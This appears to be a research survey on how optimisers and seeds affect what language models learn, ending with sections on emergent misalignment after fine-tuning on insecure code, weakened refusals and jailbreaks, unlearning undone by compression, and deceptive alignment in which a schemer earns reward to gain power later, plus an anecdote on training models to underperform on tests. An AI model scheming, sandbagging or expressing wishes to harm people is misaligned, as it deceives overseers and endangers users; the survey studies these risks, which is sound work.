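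Models trained from different seeds became more alike early on, while they were learning how common each token is. Between about step 256 and step 2,000, as they began to use context, they moved sharply apart, although their loss kept falling. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, but the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. The models agreed most on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the". On infrequent tokens, they finished further apart than they were before training. Muon's reported advantage over Adam is also on rare facts, so researchers who study it need to be especially careful about variation between seeds.

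Sometimes the random seed determines whether a model acquires an ability. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. At many model sizes, the runs formed two clusters, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly could not. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size. A researcher who trained only one model at each size might see a sudden jump or a smooth rise, depending on the seeds.

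Zhao and colleagues also took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion weights, and replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random weights. They trained 80 versions on a mixture of news text and examples from MMLU, a multiple-choice test. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, the versions split into two clusters, one that learned to answer in the required format and one that scored near zero. The clusters remained when they measured loss instead of accuracy, so scoring answers as right or wrong did not create them. This method takes much less compute than repeating pre-training, but it randomises only part of the model and may not reproduce the variation between complete runs.

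### How many runs does a comparison need?

Suppose an engineer trains n models with each of two optimisers and compares their average scores. If scores within each group have a standard deviation σ, each average varies by σ/√n and the difference between the averages by σ√(2/n). The number of runs per optimiser needed to detect a true difference δ is

n = 2(z₁ + z₂)²σ² / δ²

Setting z₁ to 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the optimisers do not differ. Setting z₂ to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real, which is called 80% power. On pixelated images the spread, σ, is 2.4 points, so for a true difference of 2 points the formula gives 2 × 2.8² × (2.4/2)² = 22.6. The engineer therefore needs 23 runs per optimiser, or 46 in all. Detecting a difference of 1 point would take four times as many runs.

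The formula assumes that:

- the runs are independent
- both groups have the same standard deviation, which the engineer knows in advance
- the scores roughly follow a bell curve
- the engineer makes one comparison, chosen before seeing the results.

Estimating σ from the same runs means each optimiser needs about one extra run. Making several comparisons is a bigger problem. With 15 independent tests at the 5% level and no true differences, the chance of at least one false alarm is 54%.

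Ruan and colleagues compared Muon and Adam using three seeds. With three runs per optimiser and a standard deviation of 2.4 points, an engineer would detect a two-point difference only about one time in six. Their comparison is likely to be more sensitive than that, because averages over many corruptions probably vary less than scores on pixelated images alone. A larger test set would make each model's score more precise but would not reduce the spread between models.

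Pairing the runs can reduce the number needed. If each pair shares its initial weights and data order, and the two scores in a pair have a correlation of 0.5, 12 runs per optimiser are enough instead of 23. The benefit disappears if the shared weights and data order affect the two optimisers' scores in unrelated ways.

Abilities that appear in some runs and not in others need a different calculation. If an ability appears in half of the runs with either of two optimisers, one run of each will give opposite results half the time, which could look like a large effect of the optimiser. Distinguishing a success rate of 50% from one of 70% with the same power takes about 90 runs per optimiser.

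A statistically clear difference can still be small compared with the random variation between training runs. In the two-point example, a model trained with the better optimiser would score lower than one trained with the worse optimiser about 28% of the time. For a laboratory that releases one model, the seed could easily change the score by more than the optimiser does. However, a consistent shift from the optimiser affects every model trained with it, while the seed's effect varies from run to run.

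### The sceptical case

A sceptic can accept that optimisers change what small networks learn and still expect little effect in a large language model. On average over the training distribution, a language model's loss equals the unavoidable uncertainty of the text plus the KL divergence between the true probabilities and the model's. As the loss falls towards its minimum, that divergence shrinks, so all good models must give similar predictions. Fehlauer and colleagues note that if a model fitted the distribution perfectly, every seed would produce the same predictions. The same holds for every optimiser. The reconvergence of the larger models fits this argument, as does van der Wal and colleagues' finding that accuracy is mostly stable between seeds and improves predictably with size.

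The argument is strong for ordinary text but weaker for rare situations. If a context makes up one in 10,000 training examples, being wrong by a divergence of 5 there adds only 0.0005 to a model's average loss. Errors in contexts that never occur in training add nothing. Loss is an imperfect guide even on ordinary tests. In the PolyPythias runs, accuracy fell between steps 10,000 and 100,000 at every size except the largest, although Fehlauer and colleagues report that these models' loss fell throughout. The largest model in these studies is also about 2,500 times smaller than Kimi K2, so we don't know how closely different runs would agree at Kimi K2's scale.

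The sceptic's other main point is that researchers often tune their new optimiser more carefully than its rival. Keller Jordan, one of Muon's inventors, set up the modded-nanogpt benchmark, in which people compete to train a language model of 124 million weights efficiently. Prime Intellect, an AI company, describes a version that fixes the model and the data. Entrants may change only the optimiser and related settings, such as the initialisation, learning rate and weight decay, and try to reach a target loss in the fewest steps. Results must exceed a threshold for statistical noise, so that nobody wins with a lucky random seed.

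*Leaderboard*, the contest's table of results, includes the repository's baselines of 26 April 2026. In the first baseline, Muon needed 3,600 steps with a learning rate of 0.02 and a weight decay of 0.01. Raising both settings by a quarter reduced the number of steps to 3,500. Someone who compared a new variant with the first baseline could therefore report a gain of nearly 3% that came entirely from tuning.

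AdamW needed 5,625 steps, and the gap between it and Muon is about 21 times as large as the gain from retuning Muon. Small adjustments are unlikely to close that gap, though entrants may have worked less on AdamW because most of them start from Muon. Step counts also leave out the extra time Muon takes per step.

In *AdamW or Muon?*, Lingle tried to equalise training time instead. He tested five learning rates for each optimiser on a model with 4.7 billion weights, and gave Muon fewer steps to allow for its slower updates. The best AdamW run reached a loss of 2.243 and the best Muon run 2.237, which means that Muon gave the correct token a probability about 0.6% higher on average. Jingyuan Liu and colleagues at Moonshot AI had estimated that Muon roughly halves the computing needed.

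The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because loss falls very slowly late in training, so a small difference in final loss can correspond to a large difference in steps. But the size of Muon's advantage does depend on how experimenters measure it. *Muon is Not That Special* (Shumaylov, Da Costa and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2025 benchmark studies, by Wen and others and by Semenov and others, which found that the advantages of Muon and similar optimisers shrink when the baseline is properly tuned and depend strongly on batch size.

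These benchmarks measure training speed, but weak tuning can also create false differences in behaviour, because an undertuned model may have learned less or taken smaller steps. In the reinforcement learning experiments described earlier, most of Muon's advantage disappeared once the experimenters matched the size of the updates. All successful runs in the contest stop at nearly the same loss, so a researcher could compare how the finished models behave without correcting for differences in loss.

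### Step size or geometry?

Shumaylov and colleagues argue that the geometry of Muon's update hardly matters for performance. Theorists usually explain Muon's success by this geometry, in which all singular values are equal, as follows from the spectral norm. The paper builds a family of optimisers called Freon, whose step is (GGᵀ)^(−c)G for a gradient matrix G. This turns each singular value σ of G into σ^(1−2c), apart from an overall scale. Setting c to 0 gives SGD, and setting it to ½ gives Muon. Above ½, the order of the singular values reverses, so weak directions get larger steps than strong ones. When c is ⅔, singular values of 3 and 1 become 0.69 and 1.

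Freon with c near ⅔ reverses the order of the singular values, which no optimiser derived from a norm that depends only on singular values can do. It still closely matched Muon on a small GPT-2 language model. Deleting the largest singular values and leaving the others unchanged did better than SGD but worse than Muon.

Their other optimiser, Kaon, scrambles the singular values. It uses repeated passes, like Muon's Newton–Schulz iteration, but each pass turns a singular value σ into 4.1σ(1 − σ²)², which produces chaotic, almost random values. For example, 0.95 and 0.32 become 0.04 and 1.05 after one pass, then 0.16 and 0.05 after the next. Kaon's loss was close to Muon's in runs with three seeds.

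Shumaylov and colleagues explain this by step size. They write the change in loss from one step as

change in loss = −Φ(γs − ½s²)

where s is the learning rate multiplied by the curvature of the loss along the step. γ measures how well the batch gradient represents the full gradient in that direction, and Φ measures how much the loss can fall there, given its curvature. The best step has s = γ and lowers the loss by ½Φγ². A step half as long achieves three quarters of this, and a step twice as long achieves nothing. An optimiser therefore works well if the best step length changes little during training, because engineers set the learning rate in advance.

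In a simplified regression problem, gradient descent lowered the loss more than spectral descent when both used the best step length at every update. But the best length for gradient descent varied too widely between updates for any practical schedule to follow, while for spectral descent it stayed almost constant. This explanation is less secure for language models, because Shumaylov and colleagues found that the simplified problem did not describe GPT-2 well and that the best value of c for GPT-2 changed from batch to batch.

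Geometry could also still partly explain Kaon's success. If Kaon's singular values are independent of the original ones, it gives every direction the same strength on average over many steps, as Muon does at each step. Freon's success is harder to explain geometrically, because Freon consistently favours weak directions.

Shumaylov and colleagues judged the optimisers by loss, so their argument does not show whether the optimisers reach different solutions. The theory of learning order suggests that they do, because an optimiser that takes larger steps in weak directions than in strong ones should learn weak patterns even earlier than Muon does. Comparing Muon, Kaon and Freon at equal loss on a task with a spurious feature would test this.

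### Data and the Kimi models

The amount of relevant data can matter more than the seed. In the Qwen2.5-0.5B experiment, Zhao and colleagues varied the share of MMLU examples. At 5%, most of the 80 versions scored near zero. At 10%, they split into two clusters. Above 20%, the split disappeared, and every version scored around or above the 25% expected from guessing. A model three times as large succeeded with every seed even at 10%.

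They did not vary the optimiser, so their results don't show how its effect compares with that of data. Vasudeva and colleagues allow a rough comparison with their test on images of digits placed above photographs. Retraining the last layer on balanced data helped far more in that test than switching from SGD to Adam, which supports the sceptic when a developer knows which feature is misleading.

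Because data matter so much, comparing finished commercial models reveals little about optimisers. Some users find that Kimi models answer in a distinctive way and wonder whether Muon is partly responsible. It could be, but Moonshot AI chose its own training data and put a lot of effort into curating it. Kimi K2 also differs from models trained with AdamW in its architecture and fine-tuning. Its training schedule is another possible cause, since varunneal, a blogger on optimisers, notes that its developers increased the batch size partway through training.

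Suppose we could score this distinctiveness and found a 10-point gap between Kimi K2 and a model trained on other data with AdamW. The data might account for 9 points and the optimiser for 1, or the other way round, and we could not determine which from these two models alone. To test the idea, we would need to train a version of Kimi K2 on the same data with a well-tuned AdamW, and repeat the training of both versions enough times to measure how much the style varies with the seed.

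## Can the optimiser change how safely a language model behaves?

Fine-tuning a language model on one narrow task can change its behaviour on subjects the task never mentions. In 2025, Betley and others fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with security flaws. When they asked it unrelated questions, its answers sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. They called this emergent misalignment. The training examples contained no such statements, so the harmful answers depend on how the model generalises, and the optimiser could plausibly affect how often they appear.

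### Conflicting reports about Muon

The most direct test is *Evil Spectra: How Optimisers Can Amplify or Suppress Emergent Misalignment* (2026). Two participants in an online discussion of fine-tuning experiments disagreed about its result. One wrote that Muon led to less emergent misalignment and SGD to more. The other replied that the paper's first figure shows SGD causing less than Muon. The discussion did not settle who was right, so neither account is a safe basis for choosing an optimiser.

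One participant in the discussion had a recurring worry that an alignment method that relies on what models learn in pre-training might fail because an engineer switches from AdamW to Muon to gain another 2% in performance. This worry is speculative. Another participant said that colleagues had tried using different optimisers to train models to deliberately underperform on tests, which is a hard task, and had not succeeded. This is only an anecdote, but researchers seldom publish such negative results.

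Comparing optimisers at equal loss is especially important here. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that misalignment usually rose as the loss on the narrow task fell, for instance in a Qwen model with 32 billion weights trained on risky financial data.

The same experiments varied the learning-rate schedule and found no meaningfully different solutions. The largest difference in score between runs shrank as the evaluation grew, as we would expect if much of it was sampling noise. The runs may all have reached the same minimum, or different minima that share the problem. This is evidence against the schedule having a large effect once loss is equal, but the experiments did not test the update rule.

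### How often the effect recurs

Emergent misalignment is less consistent than the original result suggested. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models from four families, with 4 billion to 671 billion weights. They trained one version of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, and repeated this with a second random seed for all but one model. Each run made one pass through 5,400 examples. The training used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them.

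To measure misalignment, they gave each model 240 unfinished sentences and collected three completions of each. One sentence began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A DeepSeek model trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code wrote about threatening the person with a gun. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored every completion from 0 to 10, where 10 is fully aligned.

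Schreiber and Goldstein subtracted the average score of the insecure version from that of the secure version. This removes the general damage that any fine-tuning on code might do. They counted a model as misaligned if the gap was statistically significant. Five of the open models met this standard on at least one seed:

| Model | Weights | Gap, first seed | Gap, second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
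| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

Only the first two models showed the effect on both seeds, which gives the headline figure of 2 in 12. That figure depends on the significance cut-off of 0.05, which Llama-3.1-70B narrowly missed on the first seed with a p-value of 0.051. All five models had a positive gap on both seeds, so we can't conclude that the other three are immune.

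The seed alone can also make a large difference. The two DeepSeek-V3.1 gaps differ by 1.36 points, which is more than the effect in Qwen3-235B, so comparing optimisers would require more than one run of each.

Larger models tended to show larger gaps (a correlation of 0.67). Schreiber and Goldstein caution that this correlation could be due to the two largest effects, in DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o. If the pattern is real, small models will often show no emergent misalignment with any optimiser, so we can't learn much from experiments on them about how optimisers affect it.

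### Stopping before the misalignment appears

Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints during training and looked for the last one at which the insecure version was not significantly less aligned than the secure version. They measured how much of the task the model had learned by then as the share of the total increase in its rate of writing insecure code that had already happened.

In five of the seven runs with emergent misalignment, this checkpoint came after the model had learned at least 93% of the task. Training had to stop earlier in the other two runs, at 75% for one seed of Qwen3-235B and 87% for Llama-3.1-70B. On average, the models had learned 93% of the task before a significant gap appeared, which is why the paper describes them as overtrained.

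The lack of a significant gap is weak evidence that a checkpoint is safe, though. On one seed, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had a gap of 1.34 points at the end of training that was not significant, so a checkpoint could pass as safe with a larger gap than the fully trained Qwen3-235B had. Under adversarial prompts, the early checkpoint of Qwen3-235B also behaved much like the fully trained model, so stopping early may have hidden the problem more than prevented it. The early checkpoint of DeepSeek-V3.1 did better, degrading about as much as the version trained on secure code.

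Early stopping also depends on knowing which behaviour to watch. Schreiber and Goldstein separately tested whether the models repeated common falsehoods. Of the 15 runs that became less aligned or less truthful, only five became both. A developer who monitored only one of these measures could miss a decline in the other.

Early stopping failed when Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice. All of them became misaligned, on average after 39% of the training progress, and none could keep 90% of the task performance without becoming misaligned. Reckless medical advice is close in meaning to the test's questions about harm and safety, so a model that learns the task will probably do badly on the test too. Insecure code is less closely related to those questions, so training can stop after the model learns the task but before it becomes misaligned.

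OpenAI's fine-tuning service does not give customers intermediate checkpoints, so for GPT-4o Schreiber and Goldstein lowered the learning rate to 3% of its default, the only reduced rate they tried. The gap fell from 2.38 points to 0.56, while the model kept 97.7% of its task performance. The result fits the overtraining explanation, since a lower rate moves the weights less far in the same number of steps, but we would also expect it if small steps led to a different solution.

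*BLOCK-EM* (2026) separately supports the overtraining account. Its method penalises particular internal features during fine-tuning to prevent misalignment. This worked for one pass through the data, but misalignment returned when training continued. In the shorter runs, the learning rate fell steadily to zero, while the longer runs used a constant rate of half that starting value. Both schedules add up to the same total over the first pass, so larger steps early on are unlikely to explain why misalignment returned.

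### Settings in harmless fine-tuning

Companies often take a model that refuses dangerous requests and fine-tune it on ordinary instructions. Afterwards, the model can refuse dangerous requests less often, even when nothing in the new data is harmful. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, argue that much of this loss of safety comes from poor training settings.

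They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, a collection of about 15,000 harmless instructions and answers, and then gave it 520 harmful requests. With the default settings, it gave unsafe responses to 15.96% of them, or 83 requests. With the best settings they found, this fell to 4.62%, or 24 requests. They used AdamW throughout and changed only:

- the learning rate
- the batch size
- the number of batches whose gradients the computer combines before each step, which smooths the gradient much as a larger batch does
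- the number of passes through the data.

They then added weight averaging. This keeps a second copy of the weights and updates it after each step by the rule

θ_avg ← ηθ_avg + (1 − η)θ

where θ is the current set of weights and η, in this formula, is the share given to the old average. Kim and colleagues intend the average to hold the model close to its original weights, which contain its safety training. It reduced unsafe responses to 2.70%.

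| Llama-2-7B-Chat after training on Dolly | Unsafe responses | Unsafe responses to jailbreak prompts | Score on harmless prompts | General ability (MT-Bench, out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 15.96% | 57.50% | 80.48% | 4.46 |
| Best settings | 4.62% | 48.85% | 74.76% | 4.89 |
| Weight averaging | 2.70% | 37.25% | 80.00% | 4.33 |

Neither change came close to preventing unsafe responses to jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get round a model's refusals. The tuned model still responded unsafely to almost half of them, so the drop from 16% to about 5% applies to fairly direct requests.

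It is hard to see why the averaging rule works as well as it does. The ablation that gives 2.70% uses η = 0.25. If the average is kept separate from training, the original weights make up only a quarter of it after one step and less than a millionth after ten. If training instead continues from the average each time, the rule only lowers the effective learning rate by a quarter. Neither reading explains why raising η to 0.4 removed unsafe responses entirely and cut the MT-Bench score to 3.29. The measurements may well be right, but the printed formula probably omits some detail of how the method ran.

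Two other experiments by Kim and colleagues support the idea that staying near the original weights preserves safety. Models whose weights had moved further gave more unsafe responses. When the researchers added random noise directly to the original weights, the model lost its safety behaviour at a certain noise level, while its general ability declined only slowly. Refusals seem to occupy a smaller region of weight space than ordinary competence does, and large or noisy steps can move a model out of that region.

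The choice of data affected safety more than the settings did. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on 15,000 examples from another harmless collection, ORCA, it gave no unsafe responses and scored higher on MT-Bench than it did after training on Dolly. They could not fully explain this by ORCA's resemblance to safety data. A developer who can choose the data might therefore not need to tune the settings for safety.

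With the same data, training settings can also determine whether a dedicated defence works. *AsFT* (2025) tested two existing defences that rely on extra safety data. Both worked only within a narrow range of learning rates, and harmful responses rose quickly outside it. *AsFT* proposes a competing method with a wider range, so this comparison is not independent.

### Why harmless training can weaken refusals

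*Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) suggests a reason for the damage. It compared the gradient on safety examples, which lay in a few directions, with the gradient on ordinary tasks, which spread over many. The two mostly conflicted, even when the task was mathematics or coding, so a step that improved the task tended to make the model less safe.

In principle, the update rule can change how much safety a model loses for a given gain on the task. Suppose a model has two weights and the task gradient is (10, −1). If the safety gradient is (0, 1), the two objectives conflict on the second weight, where the task gradient is weak. An SGD step with learning rate η lowers the task loss by 101η and raises the safety loss by η. Sign descent, the simplified Adam from earlier, replaces the task gradient with its signs, (1, −1), and lowers the task loss by only 11η for the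 same rise in safety loss. If the safety gradient is (−1, 0) instead, the objectives conflict on the first weight, where the task gradient is strong.

| Where the gradients conflict | Rise in safety loss per unit of task improvement, SGD | The same, sign descent |
|---|---|---|
| Weak direction of the task | 0.010 | 0.091 |
| Strong direction of the task | 0.099 | 0.091 |

In the first case sign descent does nine times as much damage as SGD for the same improvement, and in the second it does slightly less. The calculation holds only for very small steps, but it shows that we cannot rank optimisers by safety in general, because the ranking depends on whether the safety directions coincide with strong or weak directions of the new task. Like sign descent, Muon strengthens weak directions relative to strong ones, though it works with whole matrices. Measuring how much of the conflict lies in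 each kind of direction would let us predict which optimiser does more damage and test that prediction.

Developers can also try to make refusals harder to break during safety training. *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* proposes a preference training method that optimises for worst-case conditions. In preference training, a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. The paper reports more robust safety on several benchmarks. Because the method changes the training objective, this result supports the general idea that optimisation matters but does not show that one update rule is safer than another.

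### Does gentler training simply learn less?

A model that barely changes during fine-tuning will still refuse the requests it refused before. Small steps and early stopping could therefore look safe only because the model learns less.

Kim and colleagues anticipated this and gave the slower runs more passes through the data. After training on Dolly, their best-tuned model scored higher on MT-Bench than the default model, so it had not lost general ability. But after training on another collection, Alpaca, it scored lower than the default (4.67 against 4.98). The Dolly model's score also fell by almost six points on harmless prompts written to resemble jailbreaks. MT-Bench tests general instruction-following, so it does not directly measure how much a model learned from either collection.

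A fairer comparison would use a task whose answers a program can check. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four models with one to eight billion weights on mathematics, science and reading tasks of this kind. They measured accuracy and safety after each of five passes through the data. To measure safety, they used a classifier called Llama Guard and 1,840 harmful questions from four benchmarks.

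Harmful responses generally rose during the first one or two passes through the training data and then fell while accuracy kept improving, so learning more did not always make the models less safe. In both eight-billion-weight models, the final rate was comparable with the rate before fine-tuning. Stopping early could in this case leave a developer with a model that is both less capable and less safe than if training had continued. Early stopping is advised for emergent misalignment, but there the training teaches a harmful habit, which this fine-tuning does not.

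Vishnubhotla and colleagues also tested SafeLoRA, a method that adjusts the fine-tuned weights after training. It takes the difference between a model's weights before and after its original safety training and uses this to define safe directions. Where the fine-tuning update departs too far from these directions, SafeLoRA projects it back onto them. The results for Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics show both why the objection matters and where it fails:

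| Version | Accuracy | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 45.94% | 5.11% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 68.46% | 6.93% |
| SafeLoRA, safest version | 49.73% | 2.50% |
| SafeLoRA, most accurate version | 67.78% | 3.18% |

The safest version kept fewer than four of the 22.5 points of accuracy that ordinary fine-tuning had added, so anyone choosing by the last column alone would have picked a model that had hardly learned the task. But the most accurate SafeLoRA version lost less than one point of accuracy and produced fewer than half as many harmful responses, so better safety does not require learning much less. On science questions, the same method lowered this model's accuracy by at least four points.

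Safety measurements are unreliable after some kinds of fine-tuning. Models trained to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter often replied to harmful questions the same way. Llama Guard labelled many of these replies unsafe, although a single letter cannot help anyone do harm. Aggressive training that only makes a model incoherent can therefore look more dangerous than it is, which would exaggerate the benefit of gentler settings.

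The main measure in Kim and colleagues' study has a related weakness. It counts a response as safe if it contains a phrase from a fixed list, such as an apology or the word "illegal", so nonsense without such a phrase counts as unsafe. Training on Dolly teaches the model to give free-form answers, which makes such nonsense less likely. GPT-4o, as a second judge, ranked the three versions in the same order. The average harm score it gave, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell from 1.59 with default settings to 1.34 with the best settings and 1.02 with averaging.

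The choice of benchmark can even reverse a conclusion. After training on mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than the original model on one of the four benchmarks and less safe on another. Vishnubhotla and colleagues did not vary the optimiser or the learning rate, so they did not test Kim and colleagues' claim directly. Their results suggest that anyone repeating the experiment should compare models at equal task accuracy, check that the answers make sense and use more than one benchmark.

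### Removing knowledge and then compressing the model

The experiments so far with known results changed only an optimiser's settings, but Lang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed the update rule itself in *Downgrade to Upgrade*. They studied unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge, such as private data, copyrighted text or hazardous information, from a finished model without retraining it from scratch.

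Unlearning usually minimises the sum of two losses, one that is low when the model no longer reproduces the unwanted material and one that is low when the model keeps its other knowledge. Lang and colleagues held this objective fixed and compared four optimisers on models that had learned the text of the Harry Potter books or BBC news articles. The optimisers were ordinary Adam, a version that compresses each entry of Adam's update to 8 bits, a 1-bit version that keeps only each entry's sign, and Sophia, which also estimates the curvature of the loss.

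After unlearning, all four models recalled similar amounts of the removed text and kept similar amounts of other knowledge. Lang and colleagues then compressed the weights to 4 bits each, a common way to make a model cheaper to run. The models trained with Adam and Sophia recovered much more of the removed text than the model trained with 1-bit Adam, and Sophia's recovered the most. Testing only the uncompressed models would not have revealed this difference.

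Compression can undo unlearning because it rounds each weight to one of a small number of values. Suppose these values are 0.1 apart and a weight starts at 0.32, which rounds to 0.3. If unlearning moves the weight to 0.34, it still rounds to 0.3 and the change disappears. The change survives if unlearning moves the weight to 0.36, because it then rounds to 0.4.

Lang and colleagues attribute the advantage of 1-bit Adam to its tolerance of noise. A small disturbance rarely changes the sign of an update entry, so the optimiser takes the same step with or without it. This explanation is incomplete, because 1-bit Adam rounds the updates during training, whereas compression later rounds the weights. Sign-based steps may simply have moved more of the weights far enough that rounding did not undo the change. Lang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that fits this account, in which a higher learning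 rate also made unlearning more resistant to compression. Comparing optimisers after their weights had moved equally far would help to distinguish the two explanations.

They also tested a much cruder kind of optimiser, called zeroth-order because it never computes a gradient. It moves all the weights θ slightly along a random direction u, then the same distance the other way, and compares the two losses:

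estimated gradient = [f(θ + μu) − f(θ − μu)] / 2μ × u

Here f is the loss and μ sets how far the weights move. For a single weight w = 3 with loss w², moving the weight by 0.1 each way gives (9.61 − 8.41)/0.2 = 6, the true gradient. With billions of weights, each random direction gives only the slope along it, so the method averages over several directions, but the estimate is still very noisy.

On average, these estimates give the gradient of a smoothed loss, the ordinary loss averaged over small random changes to the weights. To lower the smoothed loss, a model has to forget the material at its exact weights and at nearby ones. Compression is a small change to the weights, so it should be less likely to bring the material back. This explanation is more convincing than the one for 1-bit Adam because it follows from the mathematics, although compression errors are not random in quite the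 same way.

Before compression, the zeroth-order models had removed less of the text than the others and kept less of their useful knowledge. After compression, they recalled much less of the removed text than any of the other models. The models in this comparison did not behave equally well to begin with, unlike those in the comparison between Adam and its compressed versions.

Lang and colleagues checked whether the optimisers had reached different kinds of solution by mixing the weights of two trained models in varying proportions and testing each mixture. Mixtures of the Adam and 1-bit Adam (sign-based) models behaved like the two originals at every proportion, which suggests that both models lie in the same region of the loss landscape, but mixtures of the Adam and zeroth-order models did not. So 1-bit Adam did not need to reach a distant solution to resist compression, and two models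 from the same region can still respond differently to rounding.

Models that resisted compression did not always resist other changes either. When the experimenters trained the models further on some of the removed material, the sign-based optimisers beat Adam only occasionally, while the zeroth-order method kept its advantage. On a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, the zeroth-order method similarly looked worse than the alternatives at first but better after further training.

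Lang and colleagues finally combined the two approaches by alternating blocks of Adam steps with blocks of zeroth-order steps, ending with a zeroth-order block. This hybrid removed the text at least as well as Adam, kept the model's useful knowledge, and resisted both compression and further training better than Adam did. This result is the clearest evidence among these studies that a developer can choose an update rule for a safety property as well as for speed. They did not test Muon, so their results don't show whether switching to it would make unlearning more or less durable.

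### From fine-tuning to pre-training

All these results come from changing existing models. Apart from GPT-4o, the models had weights that anyone can download, and those in the unlearning experiments had about seven billion weights. The engineer in the forum comment, by contrast, would be changing the optimiser for pre-training, before the model has learned to refuse requests.

The main explanation for the fine-tuning results does not apply to pre-training. Kim and colleagues argue that small, steady steps keep a model from moving too far from a safe starting point, but pre-training starts from random weights, so it has no safe starting point. A new optimiser could affect safety in pre-training only indirectly, by changing what the model knows, how it represents harmful and harmless requests, or how deeply later safety training changes the model. The experiments on spurious features and rare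 facts make such effects plausible, but none of them included safety training.

The size of any such effect is unknown. Safety training could correct most differences left by pre-training, since developers apply it to every model and test the result. It could also correct them only for the requests it covers. Two models would then refuse the same test questions but respond differently to compression or further training, as the unlearned models did.

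## Could the training path decide which goals an advanced model acquires?

*How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a gold coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand edge of the screen, and the agent learned to go right instead of seeking the coin. Both goals earned full reward in training, so the reward cannot explain why the agent acquired one rather than the other.

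A goal here means an outcome that a model makes plans to bring about. Whether advanced models will have such goals is disputed, but Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, assumes they will in order to ask which goals they would have. He worries most about a model he calls a schemer, which has a long-term goal of its own, understands that it is in training, and earns reward in order to gain power later. Hubinger calls this deceptive alignment. During training, such a model can behave exactly like one with the intended goal.

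Hubinger thinks standard training methods will produce schemers by default. Carlsmith's gut estimate is a chance of about 25% for a somewhat better-than-human model that plans coherently and knows its situation. Both argue mainly from theory. If several goals earn the same reward, which one the model learns depends on the biases of the training process, including the optimiser's implicit bias.

### High and low path dependence

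Hubinger contrasts high and low path dependence in training. If path dependence is high, the route a run takes through the possible models strongly affects how the final model generalises. If it is low, similar runs converge on essentially the same solution whatever happens early on.

*Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Hebbar and Hubinger, 2022) describes what high and low path dependence would mean in practice. With high path dependence, training runs that differ only in their seed could produce models with different goals, as could slightly different training recipes at two laboratories. What a network learns early would tend to persist, so a safety test halfway through training would be a good guide to the finished model. With low path dependence, seeds and small changes to the recipe would matter little, but late training could erase whatever the halfway test had found.

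Switching from AdamW to Muon could be risky even if path dependence is low. The margin theorems for linear classifiers show that gradient descent tends to the same direction from any starting point, while Adam tends to a different one, so the result depends on the optimiser but not on the seed. A developer who finds the same goal in ten runs with AdamW therefore can't assume that Muon would produce it too.

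Carlsmith avoids the term "path dependence" because it combines several questions that may have different answers: whether another random initialisation would change the result, whether slightly different settings would change it, and whether it matters that training has to build a model step by step, when some other procedure might produce the final model directly.

### Evidence from repeated runs and grokking

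As evidence for high path dependence, Hubinger cites copies of the language model BERT that researchers fine-tuned on the same data, some of which generalised very differently from others. In reinforcement learning, the same set-up can succeed with one random seed and fail with another.

Carlsmith replies that such variation does not show that the training path matters. He cites work by Mingard and others, who compared SGD with a procedure that has no training path: drawing random initial weights repeatedly until a network happens to fit the training data. In their experiments, the two methods often had similar chances of producing a particular solution. Suppose the random procedure gives goal A 60% of the time and goal B 40% of the time. Training runs that imitate it would also split 60 to 40 between seeds, even though nothing that happened during training influenced the outcome.

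If every optimiser behaved much like drawing a network at random from those that fit the training data, changing the optimiser would hardly affect a model's goals. The spurious-feature experiments are evidence against that premise for small networks, because networks trained with SGD, Adam and Muon relied on the misleading feature to different degrees.

Hubinger's main example of low path dependence is grokking, in which a network that has memorised its training examples suddenly starts answering new ones correctly late in training. He argues that on arithmetic tasks the network eventually learns the exact algorithm whatever it was doing before, so its early training cannot have mattered much.

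This is weak evidence about optimisers. A questioner at Hubinger's talk reported that the grokking in his example disappears without weight decay, and Hubinger agreed that weight decay was probably the main cause. Weight decay is one of the optimiser's settings, so the convergence depended on the optimiser. In the grokking experiments described earlier, networks trained with Muon also found the rule and then repeatedly lost it. An arithmetic task also has a single rule that is right everywhere, whereas several goals can fit the training equally well.

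Networks that reach the same answers may still differ internally. *Same features, different encodings*, a 2025 conference abstract, compares grokking with steady learning on three small tasks: modular addition, handwritten digits and a classification problem from physics. The two routes led to the same features but encoded them differently. In 2022, Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence but considered high path dependence plausible too.

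### Arguments from the route

Hubinger's argument for high path dependence starts with a model that has learned rough proxies for the intended goal, such as "go right". He assumes that training is varied enough to penalise every imperfect proxy eventually. Each correction adds less reward than the one before, while learning more about the world continues to increase reward. The model will therefore probably learn how its own training works, including what it rewards, while its goals are still imperfect proxies.

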